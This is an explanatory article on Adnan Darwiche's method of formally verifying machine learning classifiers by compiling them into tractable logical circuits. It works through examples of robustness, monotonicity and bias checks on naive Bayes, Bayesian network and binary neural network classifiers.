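# Adnan Darwiche's approach to formal verification of machine learning classifiers

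## Turning a learned classifier into a logical function

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property on every possible input. Adnan Darwiche, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), applies it to classifiers, which are programs that take in the features of a case, such as a patient's test results or the pixels of an image, and output a decision. A bank might want proof that its loan classifier never rejects an applicant who differs from an approved one only in having a higher income. Testing the classifier on past applications can turn up a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists. Since 2003, Darwiche has worked with Hei Chan, Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and others on obtaining such proofs by converting the classifier into a logical circuit with exactly the same input-output behaviour and then checking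 the property on the circuit.

The method is based on the observation that classifiers learned from data often implement discrete decision functions, even though they compute with numbers internally (Darwiche, 2020, *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*). A decision function maps each possible input of a classifier to its decision, leaving out the internal probabilities or weights. If every feature has finitely many values and there are finitely many decisions, this mapping is a finite table, which logic can express exactly. Chan and Darwiche first made the point in 2003 about naive Bayes classifiers, which compute the probability of a class and compare it with a threshold, but it also applies to a neuron.

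### A neuron with three inputs

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give a small example. Their neuron has inputs A, B and C, each 0 or 1. It fires, meaning that it outputs 1, exactly when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

Three two-valued inputs make eight cases. The last column of the table bears on robustness, which comes up below.

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output | Flips needed to change the output |
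|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 1 |

The output column is the decision function. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", it is the formula

[¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)] ∨ [C ∧ A ∧ B].

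For the output to be 1, at least one of A and B must be 1 if C is 0, and both must be 1 if C is 1. This formula gives the right output in all eight cases. It doesn't record how far the sum is above the threshold, so 0.95, which is just above it, and 2.10, which is well above it, both count as 1. A neuron with the simpler rule A + B − C ≥ 1 has the same eight outputs, so anything proved about one neuron's decisions also holds for the other's.

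An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a graph that represents the same function. It tests yes/no features one at a time, in the same order along every path, and each path ends in 0 or 1. With the order C, A, B, the neuron's diagram is as follows.

- The root tests C. If C is 0, the path goes to a left-hand node for A; if C is 1, it goes to a right-hand node for A.
- At the left-hand node, A = 1 ends in output 1, and A = 0 leads on to the node for B.
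- At the right-hand node, A = 0 ends in output 0, and A = 1 leads on to that same node for B.
- At the node for B, the output is 1 if B is 1 and 0 if B is 0.

A full decision tree would need seven test nodes, but the diagram needs four because some paths end before testing every feature and others share a node. When C and A are both 0 or both 1, the output depends only on B, so one node serves both cases. For features with more than two values, such as blood type, a node has one outgoing edge per value or group of values, and the graph is called an ordered decision diagram (ODD), which is the more general term.

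One property we might want to verify is decision robustness, the smallest number of features that one must flip to change the decision on a given input. For a decision function f and an input x, it is the minimum of d(x, x′) over all inputs x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x), where d counts the features on which two inputs differ. If f gives every input the same decision, Shi and colleagues set the robustness to infinity. In our example, the neuron fires on the input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0. Flipping A alone lowers the sum to 0.95, flipping B alone lowers it to 1.15, and flipping C alone lowers it to 1.05, all still above the threshold of 0.52. Flipping both A and B lowers the sum to 0 and the neuron stops firing, so the decision robustness is 2.

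One can also compute this number from the diagram, without the table. Each edge has weight 0 if it agrees with the input and 1 if it doesn't, and the number is the smallest total weight of any path from the root to output 0. From the node for B, the smallest total is 1, since B has to change to 0. From the left-hand node for A it is 2, since both A and B have to change, and from the right-hand node it is 1. At the root, keeping C = 0 gives 0 + 2 and switching to C = 1 gives 1 + 1, so the answer is 2 either way. The calculation handles each node once, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the diagram. For Boolean functions in general, Shi and colleagues prove that deciding whether the robustness of an input reaches a given number is coNP-complete. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

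A classifier is monotone in a feature if, for every input, raising that feature from 0 to 1 with everything else unchanged never turns a positive decision into a negative one. The bank's question about income is about monotonicity. Four pairs of rows in the table differ only in A. When A goes from 0 to 1, the output rises in two of the pairs and stays the same in the other two. The same is true of B. For C, the output falls in two pairs and never rises. The neuron is therefore increasing in A and B and decreasing in C. The signs of the weights are enough to show this for a single neuron. They may not be enough in a network, where one feature can affect the output through both positive and negative weights, and then someone has to check the function itself.

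### Why the form of the circuit matters

A table of eight rows can list every input to a function of three binary variables, but a classifier of 16-by-16 black-and-white images has 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs, far too many to list. Its decision function therefore needs a compact form. Circuits of and-gates, or-gates and inverters are compact and often easy to construct. If each neuron in a network has a circuit, connecting these circuits the way the network connects its neurons produces a circuit for the whole network.

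Questions about a general circuit can be hard to answer. Deciding whether any input makes it output 1 is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and counting such inputs is at least as hard. Compilation converts a classifier or formula into a tractable circuit, which computes the same function but has a structure that allows certain questions to be answered in time polynomial in the circuit's size. Most of the work is in the conversion, which happens only once, however many questions follow. Darwiche starts from circuits in which inverters appear only next to the variables. Any circuit can be put in this form while at most doubling in size, but tractability requires further restrictions on the gates.

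Decomposability requires that the inputs of an and-gate share no variables. Inputs that share variables can conflict. For example, A and ¬A can each be true, but never together. In a large circuit, such conflicts can originate many layers below the gate they affect. Inputs that share no variables cannot conflict, so the and-gate can be true exactly when each of its inputs can. A single pass from the bottom of the circuit to the top therefore decides satisfiability in time linear in the circuit's size.

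Counting the positive inputs also requires determinism, which means that at most one input of an or-gate is true under any setting of the variables. The inputs of each or-gate must also mention the same variables, a condition called smoothness that a program can enforce in quadratic time at most. Given both properties and smoothness, a program can write a 1 at every variable and negated variable, multiply at the and-gates, add at the or-gates, and read off the number of positive inputs at the top. The neuron's formula is not deterministic, because it contains A ∨ B, and A and B can both be true. Two settings of A and B make A true and two make B true, so adding gives 4, although only three settings satisfy A ∨ B; the setting where both equal 1 is counted twice. Rewriting the expression as A ∨ (¬A ∧ B) gives 2 + 1 = 3. The single positive case with C = 1 brings the total to 4, as in the table.

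Counting inputs can answer questions that a search for one counterexample does not. For example, Darwiche asks what proportion of the inputs that cause a neuron to fire set a particular feature to 1. For the neuron above, the proportion is three quarters for each of A and B, and one quarter for C.

OBDDs are always decomposable and deterministic. A node that tests a variable X is equivalent to the circuit (X ∧ f₁) ∨ (¬X ∧ f₀), where f₁ and f₀ are the parts of the diagram below its two edges. The and-gates are decomposable because X is not tested again below the node. The or-gate is deterministic because X and ¬X cannot both be true.

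A sentential decision diagram (SDD), a type of circuit that Darwiche introduced in 2011, generalizes the OBDD by branching on whole formulas, exactly one of which is true for any input. For the neuron, an SDD could branch on A and B together. If both are 1, the output is 1; if exactly one is 1, the output is ¬C; if neither is 1, the output is 0. A binary tree over the variables determines which variables are grouped at each branching, and OBDDs are the special case in which every branching is on a single variable. Branching on formulas can make an SDD exponentially smaller than an OBDD for the same function.

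SDDs are also convenient to build. A program can negate one in linear time, and can join two by "and" or "or" in time proportional to the product of their sizes. So it can work through a network's circuit gate by gate, keeping an SDD at every stage. But the product bound allows the result of one step to be much larger than its inputs, and the next step starts from that result.

Circuits with stronger properties make more questions easy to answer, but they are typically larger. The size of an SDD can range from linear to exponential in the number of variables, depending on the tree. Compiling even a single neuron is NP-hard, as Shi and colleagues note. "Linear time" here means linear in the size of the circuit, which may be enormous or infeasible to build. An exact logical form always exists, since a truth table is one, but experiments must determine whether trained functions have small circuits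 and whether a compiler can find them.

### The case for reasoning about learned systems

Darwiche presents this work as a new use for logic. Since John McCarthy proposed the idea in 1959, AI researchers had used logic mostly to represent knowledge about the world and draw conclusions from it. Darwiche concedes that this use has declined, because purely symbolic descriptions proved brittle in key applications and learned, numeric ones came to dominate. But he argues that logic can also be used for "reasoning about what was learned". Logic may be too brittle to capture some aspects of the real world, but it provably suffices to capture the behaviour of a classifier with discrete inputs and outputs. He writes that classifiers are now "additional inhabitants of the real world" and deserve study as such, even if engineers built them by ad hoc means.

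The argument requires discrete features, but some numeric features can be made discrete without changing the classifier's output. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, discusses a decision tree that compares age only with 18 and 40, and body mass index only with 25, 27 and 30. These thresholds create three age intervals and four body mass index intervals, which divide patients into twelve groups, and the tree treats everyone in a group alike. A neuron with real-valued inputs generally has a decision boundary that slants across the features, so dividing each feature into intervals can only approximate it.

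Such a proof also concerns only the classifier. For example, a loan classifier can be provably monotone in income and still predict repayment poorly.

The contrast between a learned function and knowledge of the world goes back to Darwiche's 2017 essay *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, which described neural networks as functions that engineers fit to data, without the explicit models that earlier AI researchers had thought necessary. The July 2017 draft mentions "verified AI systems" only in a footnote, as a sign that safety concerns were beginning to affect the technology. The essay made the cover of the October 2018 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (UCLA Samueli, *Whereto AI?*, 2018).

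In that draft, Darwiche is cautious about how far people should trust AI systems. He proposes that certain systems carry labels, as drugs do, and cites the suggestion that the name "self driving car" leads some drivers to expect more than the technology warrants. His technical work emphasizes guarantees. The 2023 tutorial covers how to explain a classifier's decisions, for instance by finding the smallest changes to an input that would change the decision, and it starts from the same logical representation of the classifier. Darwiche distinguishes explanations that come with "hard guarantees" from those produced by methods that can only query the classifier from outside. He grants that the outside methods tend to scale better, but regards their results as approximations.

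Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, again promise hard guarantees, and their motivating example is a classifier that helps doctors reach a diagnosis. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, apply the approach to random forests, classifiers in which many decision trees vote. They also extend decision robustness to features with more than two values, defining it as the smallest number of features that must change, each to any other value, before the decision changes. They acknowledge that methods using a SAT solver, a program that finds an input making a logical formula true or proves that none exists, can handle more trees, though these methods normally look for one explanation at a time. Compilation takes more computation, but it lets a user efficiently list all the explanations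 of a decision, compute its robustness and find every shortest way to reverse it.

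## Verifying a Bayesian network classifier

A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are variables, with arrows running from parent nodes to their children. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. To use the network as a classifier, one chooses a class variable, such as whether a patient is pregnant, and some features, such as test results. The classifier outputs 1 when the probability of the class, given the features, reaches a threshold. Verifying it with a decision diagram requires building the diagram without going through every input. Chan and Darwiche found a way to do this for the simplest networks in 2003, and Shih, Choi and Darwiche extended it to other structures in 2018 and 2019.

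### Naive Bayes classifiers

In a naive Bayes network, the class is the only parent of every feature and there are no other arrows, so the features are independent of one another given the class. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, because evidence then simply adds up:

log-odds of the class given the input = prior log-odds + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

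The weight wᵢ is the logarithm of the probability of feature i's observed value when the class is positive, divided by its probability when the class is negative. If we fix the first k features, their weights become constants, and adding them to the prior gives a smaller naive Bayes classifier over the remaining n − k features. So any two settings of the first k features give smaller classifiers that differ only in their priors.

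Changing a classifier's prior often leaves its decisions unchanged. Chan and Darwiche give the example of a classifier that detects pregnancy from three tests, with a prior probability of 0.87 and a threshold of 0.9, which is 2.197 in log-odds. The weakest positive input has log-odds of 3.327 and the strongest negative input has 0.619. The prior can fall until the weakest positive input is exactly at the threshold, or rise until the strongest negative input is just below it, without changing any decision. Every prior from 0.684 up to (but not including) 0.970 therefore gives the same decision function. This range, which Chan and Darwiche express in log-odds, is the classifier's equivalence interval.

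Their compiler builds the diagram from the root down. When it reaches a new setting of the first k features, it computes the log-odds so far and looks for an existing node at the same depth whose equivalence interval contains that value. If it finds one, it connects the new path to that node and builds nothing further for that path. Otherwise, it creates a node and builds everything beneath it. It then computes the node's interval by shifting each child's interval by the weight on the connecting edge and taking the intersection of the shifted intervals.

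With n yes/no features, the diagram has at most 2^k nodes at depth k, one for each setting of the first k features. It also has at most 2^(n−k) + 1 nodes at that depth, because as the prior rises, the decision function changes only when one of the 2^(n−k) settings of the remaining features crosses the threshold. The smaller of these two limits is largest halfway down the diagram, so the total number of nodes is at most of order 2^(n/2). With 30 features, there are about a billion possible inputs, but the diagram has at most 98,317 nodes.

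Classifiers trained on real data often compiled into diagrams much smaller than the bound. One that sorts mushrooms by 22 features has about 10¹⁴ possible inputs and a bound of about 10⁸ nodes, but Chan and Darwiche compiled it into a diagram of 43,638 nodes. They attribute such small diagrams to the many zeros and ones in the learned probability tables. They built a diagram of about 60,000 nodes in less than five seconds.

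Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, prove that compiling a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard, so an algorithm that is efficient in every case is unlikely to exist. Their proof is a reduction from number partitioning, the problem of deciding whether a list of positive integers a₁, …, aₙ can be split into two groups with equal sums. They construct a classifier with an even prior in which feature i contributes +aᵢ if it is 1 and −aᵢ if it is 0, so an input's log-odds is the difference between the sums of two groups. Swapping the groups reverses the sign, so exactly half the inputs have positive log-odds unless an equal split exists, in which case some inputs have log-odds of zero and fewer than half are positive. Counting the positive inputs of a compiled diagram takes linear time, so a compiler that always ran in polynomial time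 could be used to solve number partitioning, an NP-complete problem, in polynomial time.

### Networks with other structures

In most Bayesian networks, the features depend on each other even when the class is known, so fixing some of them changes more than the class prior. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) gives the example of a small classifier that predicts whether a film will succeed (C = 1). Its features are an adapted screenplay (A), cinematography (G), a famous cast (F) and marketing (M). The network also has two hidden variables, N₁ and N₂, and the classification threshold is 0.5.

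| Variable | Probability that it is 1 |
|---|---|
| C | 0.5 |
| A | 0.7 if C = 1; 0.6 if C = 0 |
| N₁ | 0.9 if C = 1; 0.3 if C = 0 |
| N₂ | 0.7 if N₁ = 1; 0.3 if N₁ = 0 |
| G | 0.6 if N₁ = 1; 0.5 if N₁ = 0 |
| M | 0.9 if N₂ = 1; 0.2 if N₂ = 0 |
| F | 0.9 if N₁ = N₂ = 1; 0.3 if only N₁ = 1; 0.8 if only N₂ = 1; 0.1 if both are 0 |

Consider a film with A = 1 and F = 1 but G = 0 and M = 0. The probability of this combination of G, F and M, summing over N₂, is

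- if N₁ = 1: 0.4 × (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.054
- if N₁ = 0: 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.040.

Including A and the class gives 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.054 + 0.1 × 0.040) = 0.0368 for a success and 0.6 × (0.3 × 0.054 + 0.7 × 0.040) = 0.0265 for a failure. The even prior cancels, so the probability of success is 0.0368 / (0.0368 + 0.0265), or about 0.58. For the other three settings of G and M, the probability is between 0.63 and 0.67. A = 1 and F = 1 therefore determine the decision, whatever G and M are.

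To compile such a network, the 2019 algorithm searches for a splitting variable, a hidden variable that, once fixed, makes a group of later features independent of the class and the earlier features. In the film network, N₁ does this for F and M, with A and G as the earlier features. For each setting of A and G, the algorithm constructs a subclassifier, a smaller network in which N₁ is a child of the class and F and M are the only features. The subclassifier's tables for C and N₁ incorporate the values of A and G, and a theorem guarantees that it makes the same decisions on F and M as the original network would.

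The four subclassifiers differ only in their tables for C and N₁, so one number is enough to compare them. Let r be the probability of the observed F and M if N₁ = 1, divided by their probability if N₁ = 0. It is 2.54 when both features are 1, 1.69 when only F is, 0.58 when only M is, and 0.34 when neither is. With A = G = 1, multiplying out the tables shows that the classifier predicts success exactly when

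0.378r + 0.035 ≥ 0.108r + 0.210,

which means r ≥ 0.65. The cutoff is 0.97 for A = 1, G = 0, and 1.39 for A = 0, G = 1. All three cutoffs lie between 0.58 and 1.69, so these subclassifiers make identical decisions: they predict success whenever F = 1. The algorithm compiles one of them and reuses the result for the others. For A = G = 0 the cutoff is 2.08, and success requires both F and M. (The published equivalence intervals use the inverse of r, which leads to the same merges.)

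The finished diagram has five nodes and represents the function F ∧ (A ∨ G ∨ M). In a larger network, the algorithm repeats the procedure inside each subclassifier, using further splitting variables to divide the features into successive blocks. It caches each compiled subclassifier with its equivalence interval and uses binary search to look for an equivalent one in the cache. The 2018 paper gave an upper bound of order 2^(3n/4) nodes for tree-shaped networks with yes/no features. The 2019 algorithm matches the naive Bayes bound of 2^(n/2) for some families of networks with more complicated structure.

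### Checking properties on the diagram

*Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), also by Shih, Choi and Darwiche, uses compiled diagrams to verify classifiers for medical diagnosis and educational assessment. Shih sets out the algorithms in his UCLA master's thesis, *Explaining Classifiers* (2019). He asks, for example, whether a student who passed a test was only a few answers away from failing, which is a question about decision robustness.

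The robustness computation is recursive. For a positive input that sets the feature at the current node to y, it is

robustness(f) = min{robustness(f with y), 1 + robustness(f with y flipped)}.

The value is 0 if the remaining function is always 0, and infinite if it is always 1. This is the linear-time path calculation described above for a neuron. For the film with all four features at 1, keeping A = 1 leads to a node that tests F. At that node, keeping F = 1 gives infinity and flipping F gives 1 + 0 = 1. Flipping A first cannot give a smaller value, because it uses one flip and the film is still a predicted success. The decision robustness is therefore 1.

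Calculating the probabilities gives the same result. With A = G = M = 1 and F = 0, the probability of the other observations is 0.6 × 0.105 = 0.063 if N₁ = 1, and 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.090 if N₁ = 0. The totals are 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.063 + 0.1 × 0.090) = 0.0460 for success and 0.6 × (0.3 × 0.063 + 0.7 × 0.090) = 0.0491 for failure. The probability of success falls from 0.67 to about 0.48, just under the threshold.

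To test monotonicity, a program compares the diagram with X = 0 to the diagram with X = 1 for each feature X. The classifier is monotone if, for every feature, each input that is positive with X = 0 is also positive with X = 1. For the film feature A, the restricted functions are F ∧ (G ∨ M) when A = 0 and F when A = 1, so the condition holds, as it does for the other three features. Shih describes this as the simpler way to run the test. A faster algorithm from the literature on decision diagrams takes time quadratic in the diagram's size.

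A feature is irrelevant if changing it never changes the decision. In a reduced diagram, which has no redundant tests or duplicate nodes, a program can identify irrelevant features just by checking which ones no node tests. This can be useful when a network contains several possible class variables, since many features may be irrelevant to the one that interests the user.

A program verifies an if-then rule, such as "if A = 1 and F = 1, predict success", by following only the edges that agree with the condition and checking that no path ends in 0. Shih and colleagues (2018) found rules of this kind in a naive Bayes classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. The classifier's diagram has 630 nodes. Under one rule, four particular yes votes and five particular no votes guarantee the answer "Republican", whatever the other seven votes are.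 In *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024), Stępka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski used a SAT solver to check if-then rules and monotonicity.

### Small diagrams, long compilations

The 2019 experiments included a network from Andes, a system that tutors students in physics. One classifier from this network assesses a student from 24 features, which have 16,777,216 possible combinations of values. Shih and colleagues compiled the classifier into a diagram of just 47 nodes, though this took 11,708 seconds (about three and a quarter hours). They then proved that the classifier is monotonic, so no student can get a worse assessment by doing better on one of the features. They also found a student whose positive assessment would become negative if a single feature changed.

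The table shows some of their results, as reported in Shih's thesis. A network can appear more than once because each choice of class variable makes a separate classifier.

| Network | Features | Largest block | Diagram nodes | Compilation time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer faults (win95pts) | 16 | 13 | 890 | 5 |
| Medical (cpcs54) | 13 | 12 | 92 | 69 |
| Andes, class TK | 24 | 18 | 47 | 11,708 |
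| Andes, class VKE | 24 | 19 | 2,107 | 27,495 |
| Andes, class MDA | 24 | 19 | 5,454 | 26,614 |

The diagram's size depends on how many different decision functions remain after some features are fixed, which may be very few. Compilation time depends on how much the algorithm must compute before it can identify which of these functions are the same. Within a block of features, it expands every setting as a decision tree and can merge equivalent functions only at the end. A block of 18 yes/no features has 262,144 settings. The algorithm must also compute probabilities in the original network, and the time each computation takes can grow exponentially with the network's treewidth, a measure of how far its structure is from a tree. The Andes network has 223 nodes and an estimated treewidth of 18.

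Shih compares two versions of another network, with 27 and 30 features. The largest block grew by 11 features, and the compilation time rose by two orders of magnitude. From 30 to 33 features, the largest block grew by only two, and the time roughly doubled. The number of features alone is therefore a poor predictor of compilation time. The threshold also matters, since a threshold that puts nearly all inputs on the same side can give a tiny diagram. The largest case in the 2019 paper had 38 features and took 91,332 seconds, more than 25 hours, to compile into a diagram with 22,508 nodes. A change to the network's probabilities may require compiling it again.

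### When a monotonicity test fails

A failed test produces a counterexample, a pair of inputs that differ in one feature, where the input with that feature set to 1 gets the worse decision. The builder then has to work out why. The congressional classifier fails the test, but the failure is harmless. In a naive Bayes classifier with yes/no features, each feature always pushes the log-odds in the same direction, so a failure can only mean that some yes votes count as evidence for the Democrats. Reversing the coding of those votes would make the classifier monotone. Shih calls a function unate if such recoding is enough to make it monotone, and the diagram can be used to test for this too.

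A failure can also expose an interaction that the builder didn't intend. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, describe a college admissions classifier with five features: passing the entrance exam (E), being a first-time applicant (F), a good grade point average (G), work experience (W) and a rich hometown (R). It admits an applicant when

[E ∧ ((F ∧ (G ∨ W)) ∨ (¬F ∧ R))] ∨ [G ∧ R ∧ W].

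Applying for the first time helps in three of the 16 pairs of applicants who differ only in F and hurts in one, although Darwiche and Hirth say that the classifier highly values first-time applicants. The pair in which it hurts is from a rich hometown and passed the exam, but has neither good grades nor work experience. The classifier admits the repeat applicant and rejects the first-time applicant. Because F has opposite effects in different pairs, no recoding of F can make the classifier monotone.

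The counterexample gives the builder a specific case to examine, but the builder cannot tell from it alone whether the probabilities, the network structure or the original expectation is wrong. Counting the violations shows how common they are among possible inputs, but not among real applicants. Adjusting the probabilities may also have no effect on the classifier's decisions. In Chan and Darwiche's pregnancy example, cutting the urine test's false negative rate from 27% to 10% and its false positive rate from 10.7% to 5% changes no decisions.

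### Bias as a property to verify

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, those that should play no part in the decision, could reverse it. A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision. They connect both definitions to sufficient reasons, called PI-explanations in the 2018 paper. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of an input's feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. For the film with all features at 1, the sufficient reasons are {A, F}, {G, F} and {M, F}.

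A decision is biased exactly when all its sufficient reasons contain a protected feature. A sufficient reason without one would guarantee the same decision however the protected features changed. A classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature.

Suppose that R, the rich hometown, is a protected feature. Scott and Robin both passed the exam, have good grades and work experience, and come from rich hometowns. Scott has applied before, and Robin is a first-time applicant. The classifier admits both.

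| Applicant | Sufficient reasons with R | Sufficient reasons without R | Decision biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | {R, E, G}, {R, E, W}, {R, G, W}, {R, E, ¬F} | none | Yes |
| Robin | {R, E, G}, {R, E, W}, {R, G, W} | {F, E, G}, {F, E, W} | No |

All of Scott's reasons contain R, and he would be rejected if he had a different hometown. Robin has two reasons without R, so her admission does not depend on her hometown. But her other three reasons contain R, which proves that the classifier is biased. Since {R, E, G} is minimal, the decision for some applicant with E and G must depend on hometown, and Scott is one. An auditor can therefore sometimes detect a biased classifier from a fair decision. If none of a decision's reasons contain R, however, the classifier may still be biased in other decisions.

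There can be exponentially many sufficient reasons, but the test for a biased decision does not need to list them. For a positive decision, Darwiche and Hirth start from a circuit in which every or-gate has the form (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν), as in an OBDD, and add μ ∧ ν to each gate to cover the cases where X makes no difference. They then replace every literal that disagrees with the applicant with 0. The resulting circuit represents all the sufficient reasons together. To test for bias, they replace the remaining literals of unprotected features with 1. The decision is biased if the circuit is then false for some input. These steps take time linear in the circuit's size. For a negative decision, the same steps apply to the negated classifier.

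Once the whole diagram is available, the relevance test can show whether the classifier is biased, because a classifier is biased if and only if its reduced diagram has a node for a protected feature. The proof covers only features marked as protected. If postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, a classifier that uses postcode passes the test unless postcode is also marked as protected.

*On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) extends the method from testing single decisions to describing all of a classifier's biased decisions. In the admissions classifier above, hometown determines the outcome for everyone who passed the exam and has applied before, and for everyone who failed it but has good grades and work experience. These two groups make up 12 of the 32 possible applicants.

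## Compiling a whole neural network and measuring its robustness

A Bayesian network classifier has one threshold, which turns its final probability into a decision, whereas a step-activation neural network has a threshold in every neuron. The network's inputs are 0 or 1, but its weights may be any real numbers. Each neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Each neuron therefore has its own decision function, and the network's decision function combines them. Choi, Shi and colleagues presented the compilation approach in *Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits* (2019), at a workshop on neural network verification. In 2020, Shi and colleagues added a more efficient way to compile neurons and an algorithm for computing a network's average robustness.

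### From trained network to circuit

The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the network with smooth activations, such as the sigmoid, whose output rises gradually from 0 to 1.
2. Replace every smooth activation with a step.
3. Compile each neuron into an OBDD over its own inputs.
4. Connect the diagrams the way the network connects its neurons.
5. Convert the result into a single SDD over the network's inputs, working from the inputs upward.

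Smooth activations are used for training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it affects the error, and a tiny change usually does not alter the output of a step. Replacing the sigmoids with steps rounds each neuron's output to 0 or 1. This does not affect the decision in the last neuron, but in earlier layers it changes the inputs to later neurons, so the new network may classify some cases differently. The proofs apply to the network with steps, and its accuracy has to be measured separately.

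The fifth step is necessary because connecting tractable diagrams does not generally produce a tractable circuit. Suppose that a network has two inputs, A and B, and two hidden neurons. The first hidden neuron fires if at least one input is 1, and the second fires only if both are. The output neuron fires if the first hidden neuron does and the second does not, so the network detects whether exactly one input is 1. The connected circuit is

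(A ∨ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B).

Each half of the and-gate is true for three of the four inputs. Multiplying these counts, as one would in a tractable circuit, gives nine positive inputs, but there are only two. The multiplication fails because the and-gate is not decomposable, since both halves depend on A and B. Compilation turns the circuit into (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B), which gives the correct count.

In a larger network, the program first obtains an SDD over the network's inputs for each neuron in the first layer. A second-layer neuron's OBDD tests the outputs of these neurons. At a node that tests output H, the program replaces H with its SDD and combines that with the SDDs for the node's two branches. It repeats this for every node, layer by layer, until it has an SDD for the network's output.

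A single neuron with many inputs may have an enormous diagram. If all the neurons have small diagrams, the SDDs can still grow as the program combines them, and an intermediate SDD may exhaust the memory even if the final one would have been small.

### Two ways to compile a neuron

A neuron's weighted sum works like the log-odds of a naive Bayes classifier, so Chan and Darwiche's 2003 compiler can also compile neurons. The compiler is exact for any real weights, but its bound on the number of nodes is of order 2^(n/2) for n inputs, or about 2¹²⁸ for 256 inputs.

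The other compiler requires the weights and the threshold to be integers. It keeps a running weighted sum along each path and merges paths that reach the same depth with the same sum. If W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold, each depth has O(W) possible sums. The diagram for a neuron with n inputs therefore has O(nW) nodes and takes O(nW) time to build.

The three-input neuron from the first section, which makes the same decisions as A + B − C ≥ 1, illustrates both compilers. If the diagram tests C, then A, then B, the paths C = A = 0 and C = A = 1 both reach B with a total of 0 under the integer weights, so the integer compiler merges them. With the original weights of 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05, the totals are 0 and 0.10. The exact compiler also merges these paths, because the output equals B for any total that is at least −0.43 and less than 0.52.

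Weights with a fixed number of decimal places become integers when multiplied by a power of ten. For the original neuron, multiplying by 100 gives 115A + 95B − 105C ≥ 52, with W = 367. Keeping only one decimal place gives 11A + 9B − 10C ≥ 5, with W = 35, and the neuron still makes the same decision on all eight inputs. Each extra digit multiplies the size bound by about ten. The compilation algorithm is therefore pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers but exponential in their number of digits.

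Shi and colleagues tested how the precision of the weights affects a single neuron with 256 inputs that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. Its accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, the compiler ran out of memory in all ten runs. Rounding the weights can change the neuron's decisions, so a proof about the rounded neuron covers the original only if both have the same decision function. The safe choice is therefore to deploy the rounded neuron.

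Rounding also ignores the training data. Kennedy, Kindo and Choi (2023), in *On Training Neurons with Bounded Compilations*, instead choose the integer weights during training, keeping W within a budget B. They prove that minimizing squared error within this budget is NP-hard. But if they fit the neuron as a kind of naive Bayes model, the likelihood of the data splits into a separate term for each feature. An algorithm can then divide the budget one feature at a time, recording the best result for each amount used, in time of order nB². The same algorithm can approximate a neuron trained in the ordinary way.

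Kennedy and colleagues tried this on all 45 pairs of digits, using 28-by-28-pixel images. Their neurons were more accurate than neurons with truncated weights and had much smaller OBDDs. They propose using the method for each neuron in a network, but these experiments cover only single linear classifiers. Boyce and Choi (2025) again addressed compiling single neurons in *Anytime Compilation of Binary Neurons to OBDDS*.

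In a binarized neural network, every weight is +1 or −1, so a neuron fires when at least k of its n inputs have the values that increase its weighted sum. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses this condition to compile networks into diagrams. A single neuron's diagram cannot grow exponentially, because it needs at most k(n − k + 1) nodes, or 16,512 for 256 inputs in the worst case. Combining the neurons can still take a lot of computation. Their tool handles networks with up to 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, but it constructs diagrams only for a chosen region of the input space.

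### Averaging robustness over all inputs

Decision robustness concerns one input. To compare whole networks, Shi and colleagues define model robustness as the average decision robustness over all 2ⁿ possible inputs, each counted equally. There are too many possible images to calculate the robustness of each one separately, so their algorithm handles many inputs at once.

It starts with the function f₁ = f, which is true for all the positive inputs. It then repeatedly keeps only the inputs that would remain in the set after any single flip:

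fₖ₊₁ = fₖ ∧ (fₖ with X₁ flipped) ∧ … ∧ (fₖ with Xₙ flipped).

After the first round, the remaining inputs are those whose decision no single flip can change, and after the second, those whose decision no two flips can change. In general, fₖ is true for exactly the positive inputs with a robustness of at least k. The algorithm does the same for the negative inputs, starting from ¬f, and stops when no inputs remain.

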